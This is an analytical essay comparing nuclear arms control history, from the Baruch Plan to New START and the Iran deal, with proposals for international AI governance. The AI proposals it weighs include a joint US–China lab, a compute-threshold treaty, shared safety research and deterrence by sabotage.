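| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority, as owner or manager | Each state |
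| Who inspects | The Authority's staff, mostly while running plants and doing research | The Authority | Left for later |
| Who can veto punishment | No special rule | Nobody | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Date left open | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months |

The two governments disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. Baruch wanted the Authority to start by surveying the world's uranium, while the United States kept its bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had pointed out that American plants would stay on American soil during the transition, so a breakdown would leave the country "in a favorable position". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected publicly that the Soviets had only their uranium and the state of their research to bargain with, and would have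 to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this arrangement as a hidden American veto.

Gromyko's proposed sequence would have put the United States at risk instead. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before governments considered how to check compliance. Smaller steps might have reduced the risk to each side, but if the agreement had broken down, the United States could have rebuilt its bombs, while the Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had revealed about where the uranium was.

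The argument over the veto drew more attention. Baruch said in the speech printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He thought a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within a year, leaving too little time for a long debate. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, by the N.Z. Press Association, reported that Gromyko wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances".

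Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever the Security Council's rules. They were right about an open Soviet violation, but the veto also protected Moscow against a hostile majority that might find it guilty of smaller offences. In December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviets could still block it in the Security Council.

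Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this does not mean he wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that American officials had also lost hope by mid-1946 and were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a jointly owned authority could have worked once both sides had joined.

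The IAEA, founded in 1957, was a weaker successor that inspects nuclear material without owning it. By then prospectors had found far more uranium than expected, so controlling every mine was no longer practical, as Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. Controls on AI chips could become impractical in the same way if production spread.

### Argentina and Brazil

Since 1991 Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a shared agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country owns its plants and material. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine sites and vice versa, but they work for the agency while they do it. Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that runs ABACC, so neither can outvote the other. The senior staff post alternates between the two nationalities.

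Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since independence. In the 1970s both had military governments and ambitious nuclear programmes, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina revealed in 1983 that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium, and Brazil announced the same in 1987.

By 1991, however, little of the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil was left. The two countries had not fought since the 1850s. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and the following year they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Brazil gave Argentina diplomatic support during the Falklands War of 1982. Civilians then took over both governments, and in 1987 and 1988 each president visited the other country's enrichment plant. In 1990 the presidents jointly renounced nuclear explosives, and four months before the ABACC agreement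 they signed a treaty to create a common market. Kupchan cites the pair as an example of enemies who became friends.

ABACC therefore cannot show that a joint inspectorate would work between states preparing for war. It did have to deal with suspicion, because the armed forces had run parts of both programmes in secret, and Brazil had closed a shaft suitable for a nuclear test only in 1990. It has also lasted, and its inspections continued while President Javier Milei of Argentina and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil were openly hostile to each other.

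Two friendly neighbours might also cover for each other, so the IAEA carries out its own checks alongside ABACC, under an agreement that the two countries and both agencies signed in December 1991. Brazil still has secrets to protect, and in 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and kept them behind panels. After months of negotiation, the inspectors accepted a restricted view that still let them account for the uranium.

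### INTELSAT

The United States and a group of mostly allied countries set up INTELSAT in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system. Members invested roughly in proportion to their expected use, and their votes matched their investments. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with about 61% of the votes. Major decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held, so Comsat could block them but couldn't pass them without partners. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any one member's vote at 40%.

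Other members learned to build and operate ground stations, but INTELSAT did not give them the rockets, which shared much of their technology with long-range missiles. Even the ground stations worried some officials. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to selling one to China because it might improve Chinese military communications.

Shared ownership of INTELSAT succeeded among countries that were commercial competitors and mostly military allies. The Soviet Union did not join until 1991. It made few international telephone calls, so its vote would have been tiny, and it founded a rival organisation instead. The United States had also been years ahead in satellite technology, so it could offer other countries cheap access in return for accepting its leadership. A rival that is only months behind has much less reason to accept such an offer.

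### The Joint Verification Experiment

Rivals can also work together without a permanent body. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each host owned its bomb and test site, and either government could have called the experiment off.

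The main instrument was a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and the scientists measured the explosion's power by how fast the cable shortened. They could then compare this measurement with readings from distant earthquake stations. Each side learned how the other's rock carried the seismic signal, which had been the main technical question in the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit.

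*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) credits the experiment with helping arms control agreements progress. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new checks, and the 1974 limit on underground tests came into force. But relations had already improved by 1988, since the two governments had signed the INF Treaty the previous December. The cable was also useful only at tests announced in advance, so it could help enforce a limit on the size of explosions but could not detect secret tests.

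### A joint American–Chinese laboratory

Some proposals for AI go as far as the plans of 1946. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into the new laboratory to keep it the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power for running the models, because a country that can run only a few copies gains little from having the best model.

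Goldstein and Salib assume that coming second in an AI race could be fatal, so a state that is falling behind might attack while it still can. They think disarmament is unrealistic because a country that gave up advanced AI would lose new medicines and economic growth, whereas giving up missiles frees money for things like hospitals. But a model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader can let its rival catch up immediately.

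A state in a joint laboratory might share one model and secretly build a better one. Proponents answer that a laboratory with the best researchers and the most computing power would stay ahead of any secret project. That lead is less secure if the secret project can build on the shared model. Suppose states A and B have 100 units of computing power each and promise to contribute everything, but A hides 20 units. A's secret team could not match a laboratory with 180 units if it started from nothing. But A also receives a copy of the shared model and can use the hidden units to train it further. A's secret model would then start level with the best in the world and improve from there.

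Goldstein and Salib could reply that such a lead would last only until the laboratory released its next model. That would be enough to discourage cheating if small leads don't matter much. But the proposal is motivated by the fear that a small lead could be decisive, and in that case A and B would still have to track each other's chips and check that nobody was using them for secret training.

Leakage is intentional in this design, since researchers from both countries are supposed to learn from each other. A government that expects to win the race will see this as giving its lead away. The American chip restrictions of November 2026 are also far from an equal split of computing power.

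Goldstein and Salib do not specify who would vote on whether to train the next model, or who could stop it. If each government had two members, as in ABACC, either could halt the laboratory's work. Votes weighted by investment, as in INTELSAT, would let the larger investor dominate. The proposal also offers nothing to the rest of the world, which would face two governments sharing the most powerful technology. The laboratory could license its models to other countries, much as the Authority proposed in 1946 would have licensed reactors, but the two governments would set the terms.

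### A halt led by two powers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) want the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty rests on the belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. If that is true, the danger is the same whichever country builds it, so each has a strong interest in stopping all the others.

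Companies and states would keep their chips, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site. The rules for training would depend on how many arithmetic operations a run used:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agree |
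| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses judged safe, such as medical technology |

Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Companies could keep running existing models.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body beneath it would track chips and review training runs, and either country could veto that body's decisions. This draft gives the two strongest states a veto each because neither would join without one, whereas Baruch wanted to remove the great powers' veto.

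If the council deadlocked, the limits would stay the same but gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the council agreed. The draft's main safeguard is therefore a ban on research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the ban is controversial but argue that the limits would last only a few years without it.

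The ban on new methods also partly addresses the worry about leaks. Inspectors would see the code and data for each medium-sized run, and the technical body would share information about the runs with Washington and Beijing. But inspectors could not take data away, and a developer restricted to approved methods would have fewer new techniques to lose, though its data could still be valuable.

A more serious objection is that the arrangement concentrates power. An Indian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, and India would have no vote on the rules. States that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could act faster, but they reply that it could admit more members, and that countries that joined the agreement would gain security and access to permitted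 AI. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants. Other states might tolerate the arrangement for these reasons, but those outside the council would still have no say in it.

The draft differs from the Acheson–Lilienthal plan in where it would put dangerous equipment. In 1946 the consultants wanted to spread plants among many countries so that no state could gain much by seizing those on its own territory. Scher and colleagues want each country to gather its chips into fewer sites, partly because a rival could more easily watch those sites and, in a crisis, destroy them. Each state would be making its own AI industry easier to attack, so it would need to be quite confident that its rival would attack only if the state itself broke the agreement.

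Another problem is that the draft works best if governments stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because after that they would also have to control how people use existing models. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026 may already be that dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they suggested that the governments first exchange information and then add limits in stages.

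### Research that rivals could share

Joint research would demand much less of both governments. Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of AI safety research rivals could work on together without helping each other build dangerous systems. They assessed four areas against four risks: that the work would make AI more capable everywhere, that it would help a rival catch up, that it would expose other national secrets, and that a partner would use its access to do harm.

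| Area | Example | A danger | A way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed rules reveal security practices | Write down only what both sides already know |
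| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses the computers to build stronger models | Restrict and monitor their use |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Methods that bring out a model's full ability also help to improve it | Begin with less sensitive subjects, such as bias |

They judged that it would be easier to cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Sharing safety technology has an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made an accidental war less likely without making anyone's weapons more powerful.

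The researchers based the ratings on judgment rather than measurement and did not compare the benefits of working in each area. The answer would also depend on the details. For example, proving the size of a training run need not improve any model, but designing a device to do so might require close knowledge of a rival's chips.

Hidden flaws are a danger in joint work on verification. In the 2000s, official standards bodies approved a method of generating random numbers that the US National Security Agency had promoted. Independent cryptographers warned in 2007 that the method might contain a back door, but it stayed in the standards for years. Open development exposed the problem but did not ensure that anyone acted on it.

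Rivals who design a detector together will both know how it works, which could help either of them evade it. They would need methods that remain reliable when everyone understands them. Cryptographers have developed such methods. Two Belgians designed the encryption method that the United States adopted in 2001 after an open international competition. Its design is public, and the American government uses it to protect top-secret information.

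## Violation, enforcement and withdrawal

An instrument that both rivals trust can reveal a breach of an agreement, but the governments still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose a monitor at one of state B's data centres records a training run above the agreed cap. State A must then attribute the breach, which means finding out who was responsible and whether they intended it. B's government may have ordered the run, a company may have hidden it from the government, or an engineer may have filled in a form wrongly. Next, A has to choose a response, which could be anything from a private question to an attack.

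A state's decision to leave an agreement is separate from whether its rival has broken it. Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw after a few months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, even if nobody has broken a rule. A state can also stay in a treaty that its rival has broken.

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé complained that governments had concentrated on detecting violations and neglected how they would respond to them. Detection does little to deter a state that expects a weak response.

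### Agreements that enforce themselves

No court can compel states to keep an agreement, so it lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each state expects to do worse by breaking it than by keeping it, once the others have responded. The others can respond by ending their own restraint, imposing sanctions, building weapons to offset the violator's gain, or using force. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, describe losing the agreement as the basic punishment in arms control. The injured state also stops complying, usually by formally withdrawing.

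Punishment also harms the state that imposes it. Suppose the cap is worth 20 points a year to A, and a small violation by B reduces that to 17. If A leaves, it loses those 17 points, so B will not believe a threat to leave. B can cheat a little more each year until the cap is worth almost nothing to A. The formula for deterring a cheat left out this problem because it was based on the assumption that both states would race forever after one offence.

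The threat of a smaller penalty is easier to believe. If B gains 4 points from the violation, A could hold back exports that are worth 5 points to B and 1 to A. A would rather lose that 1 point than lose 3 every year. If B is sure to be caught, it has no reason to cheat.

By the same arithmetic, an agreement is less stable once it has little value left. If the cap is worth only 2 points to A, even a minor breach gives A a reason to leave, and if B values the cap as little, the prospect of losing it will not deter B from a breach.

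Five cases show how governments have behaved when someone broke or left an agreement.

| Case | How the other side found out | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s to 1992 | An anthrax outbreak, then a defector | Private pressure, then visits | The treaty survived, but doubts about Russia remain |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | Satellites | Public accusations and a refusal to sign a further treaty | The Soviets dismantled the radar |
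| INF Treaty, 2014–19 | Intelligence on missile tests | Talks, then American withdrawal | The treaty ended |
| New START, 2023–26 | Russia announced its suspension | The United States withheld its own data | The treaty expired |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2018–26 | The United States announced its exit | Iran exceeded the limits. Sanctions and military attacks followed | Inspectors lost access to key sites |

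### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme, partly behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about the outbreak the following year, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible for years.

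Because there were no inspectors and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, its biological weapons programme stayed secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev in private because they did not want a public quarrel to upset their other dealings with him. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia agreed that year to let British and American experts visit its sites, but the experts never got into the military sites, and the visits stopped within a few years.

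The United States could not threaten the usual penalty, which was to end its own restraint, because it had already given up biological weapons and did not want them back. The ban was therefore hard to enforce by reciprocity, although the same lack of interest had made it easy to sign.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a large radar further inland might help guide interceptor missiles. In 1983 American satellites photographed one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

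The Reagan administration called the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and some Americans wanted to leave the treaty. Some members of Congress wanted to preserve it, partly to restrain the president's own missile-defence plans. The radar was years from completion, so the United States had time to wait. In 1987 the Soviets let a group from Congress walk through the unfinished building.

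The American government found a penalty less harmful to its own interests than withdrawal. In 1988 it said it would not sign a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviets had dealt with the radar. In 1989 they agreed to dismantle it, and Foreign Minister Shevardnadze admitted that the radar had violated the existing treaty. Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that the Soviet Union then complied. The episode took six years and ended well partly because Gorbachev's government wanted the new treaty. A similar threat would have had much less effect on a government that did not want one.

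### A missile of disputed range

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres, which the treaty forbade. According to American officials, Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short ones from a mobile launcher. Each test might have looked legal alone, but together they showed that the missile could do what the treaty banned.

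Russia denied this and put the range at 480 kilometres. It in turn accused the United States of placing interceptor launchers in Romania that could also fire banned missiles. Washington did not publicly identify the Russian missile until 2017. A state that accuses a rival also has secrets to protect, because its evidence may reveal how it was collected. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign officers, but American officials stayed away because a missile's range can't be determined by looking at its container.

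The Obama administration raised the matter in talks and stayed in the treaty. In October 2018 President Trump announced the United States would leave. He cited Russia's cheating and also China, which had never signed the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and the United States tested a missile with a previously banned range that month.

Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the military balance had moved against it since 1987. He calls secret violations illegitimate, but thinks governments should sometimes adjust the terms before a dissatisfied state cheats or leaves. Adjustment would have been difficult because both countries had come to want missiles that the treaty banned, which also made losing the treaty a weak penalty for either of them.

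### New START

Russia openly breached New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would still respect the limits.

The Biden administration called Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid and withheld data about American forces, while promising to resume if Russia did. The response was proportionate and preserved the treaty, but it did not bring back the inspectors. Russia's stated grievance was the war in Ukraine, and an exchange of missile data was too weak an incentive for it to change its policy there.

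The United States then became less certain about Russia's forces. A 2024 compliance report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly for part of it. Inspectors could have helped settle the question by counting warheads on a sample of missiles.

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter the idea sounded good. But the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American answer, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reported that Trump said that day he wanted a new treaty, and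 called the old one badly negotiated and "grossly violated". Russia's refusal of inspections was a serious breach, but the published American finding on warheads was far milder than Trump's words. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the expiry also ended the two countries' regular exchanges of information and the commission where they discussed complaints.

Nothing had replaced the treaty by late 2026. In September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Trump had said that morning that China wanted the United States to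 cut 2,000 weapons first, which he would find hard. In his own remarks, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, which may be a small opening. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

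### Leaving a deal that the other side was keeping

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted intensive inspections and limits on its uranium enrichment, and other governments lifted sanctions in return. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States anyway and restored American sanctions. Opponents of the deal had objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Better inspections could not have answered these objections, because they were about what the deal allowed Iran to do. The Senate had not consented to the deal, so a new president could leave it on his own authority.

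Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American exit, then began to exceed them in stages. By June 2025 it had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level usual in weapons. Perkovich concludes that the exit left Iran much closer to being able to make a bomb.

The Iran nuclear deal had an unusual enforcement mechanism called snapback. A participant could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions on Iran would return after thirty days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, though Russia and China denied that this was lawful.

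Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA has had no access to the key ones since, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A second war began in February 2026 and ended with a memorandum in June. The head of the IAEA said the memorandum gave his inspectors access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to admit them, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

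On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China opposed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged that the council was unlikely to act, because either country can veto new measures. Iran's president said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. On 12 November Trump said the United States didn't need a deal. The next day the IAEA reported regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is believed to keep its enriched uranium, and asked to inspect the material as soon as possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

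Sanctions and bombing have punished Iran severely but have not restored inspectors' ability to monitor its uranium. Iran also has reason to doubt that compliance would protect it, since the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was complying.

Perkovich sees a wider pattern: Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating is less risky for governments that have no opposition parties or free press that might expose it. American leaders may lose more at home by compromising with an adversary than they gain abroad. They have also had to win support for treaties by funding weapons that the treaties did not limit. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the SALT talks were being used to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". The pattern rests on a handful of cases, and Russia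 departed from it when it suspended New START openly.

### Negotiating with a state that has cheated

Egel and Vaynman, writing for the website War on the Rocks, challenge five common beliefs about arms control:

- It is possible only when relations are good.
- A lack of mutual interest is the main obstacle.
- States must deal with past cheating before they negotiate again.
- Only bilateral talks, or only multilateral ones, can succeed.
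- The United States should insist on equal limits and keep subjects such as missile defence off the table.

Egel and Vaynman rely on historical examples, with no dataset or statistical test. Such examples can prove that a belief has exceptions, but not how often it holds. On the first belief, they note that the superpowers agreed on SALT I when tensions were relaxed and on the INF Treaty when they were high. They answer the second with the transparency–security trade-off. They think multilateral rules work best when a threat could come from anywhere and compliance is easy, and bilateral rules when a state is worried about one particular rival. Their examples of unequal bargains include the Iran deal and the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War. Versailles is an awkward precedent because Germany rearmed, first in secret and then openly.

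Egel and Vaynman's argument about cheating is stronger. When the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty, it was violating the ABM Treaty by building the Krasnoyarsk radar, and it was also violating the SALT II treaty of 1979. If the United States had insisted on settling these disputes first, it might have missed the chance to remove a whole class of missiles. Egel and Vaynman add that neither violation ended the treaty it breached. This is right about the ABM Treaty but doubtful about SALT II, which the Senate never approved. Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced in 1986 that the United States would stop observing SALT II's limits.

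A violated agreement may still be worth keeping for the information it provides. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. Russia had restricted some flights, but the treaty still helped the United States document Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, with pictures it could share without exposing its spies or satellites. The United States lost this source when it left the treaty in 2020.

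Egel and Vaynman recommend writing penalties into agreements so that a state can punish cheating without leaving, and they praise the snapback of UN sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal as an example. In 2025 snapback restored the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections but did not bring Iran back into compliance. This was a poor test of built-in penalties, because the United States had already left the deal and Iran was recovering from an attack. Such a penalty gives the accused state a reason to comply only if it expects the penalty to be lifted once it complies.

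### Sabotage as a penalty for AI

States might also enforce limits on AI by threatening to sabotage any project that exceeds them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

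Proponents of deterrence by sabotage, like advocates of racing, assume that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others, so a rival would try to stop any project nearing success. The rival might first spy on the project and secretly spoil its training runs, then turn to open cyberattacks, and finally strike the data centres or their power supply. If every government expects this, none has much to gain by trying to build superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes a version in which a state would limit its own AI development and threaten sabotage to make its rivals do the same.

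*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states should above all deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. It recommends that governments tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how the sabotage would escalate, and that they allow some verification so that threats could later support a formal agreement.

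#### What a rival can see

AI improves gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres can mislead because a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Spying closely enough to judge a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its secrets to get ahead.

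Invented numbers can illustrate how much false alarms matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that B is making a bid for dominance. A's intelligence services would detect a real bid 90% of the time, but would also mistake ordinary work for one 10% of the time. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If A attacked after every alarm, about two in three attacks would hit an innocent project. If B admitted inspectors and the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, about five in six alarms would be correct.

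Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to notice and respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has used one to shut down its power grid. This comparison supports their case less than they suppose, because a recursion would take place inside a rival's data centres and be harder to notice than a national blackout.

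#### Whether the threat would work

A state that threatens sabotage may itself be deterred from carrying it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore hesitate to sabotage an American project, and if it went ahead, the United States could rebuild the data centres or move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create the danger of war with or without their proposal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that the danger exists either way, but still counts escalation as a substantial drawback of deterrence.

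Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AI programme, because giving in would mean losing roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this argument in their reply. They respond that the threat would still slow a determined state, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its defiance would reveal its intentions.

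Let *W* be what B would gain by winning, *s* the chance that A's sabotage succeeds, *c* any harm to B beyond the loss of its project, and *x* what B gets if it stops. B will stop if:

***x* ≥ (1 − *s*)*W* − *sc***

Suppose *W* is 100 points and *s* is 0.8. If B gets nothing for stopping, the attack must do at least 25 points of extra harm to deter B. If an agreement gives B 20 points for stopping, such as a share of the benefits of permitted AI, A need not threaten any extra harm. Sabotage is therefore more plausible as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one.

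Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, a comparison that should worry them. Iran's uranium survived the attacks, and inspectors now know less about it than they did before. A state whose data centres were attacked would probably expel any monitors and hide its next project, and copying a model is far easier than replacing enriched uranium. Unlike Iran, China and the United States could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

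Other strategists would rather make sabotage less useful. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against disruption, drawing on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that hardened, secretive projects would cause panic. The choice depends largely on how long a lead would last. Hardened data centres would protect a state's attempt to dominate the rest if building superintelligence first made that possible. But if rivals could soon catch up, leaving data centres exposed would invite attacks over a temporary advantage.
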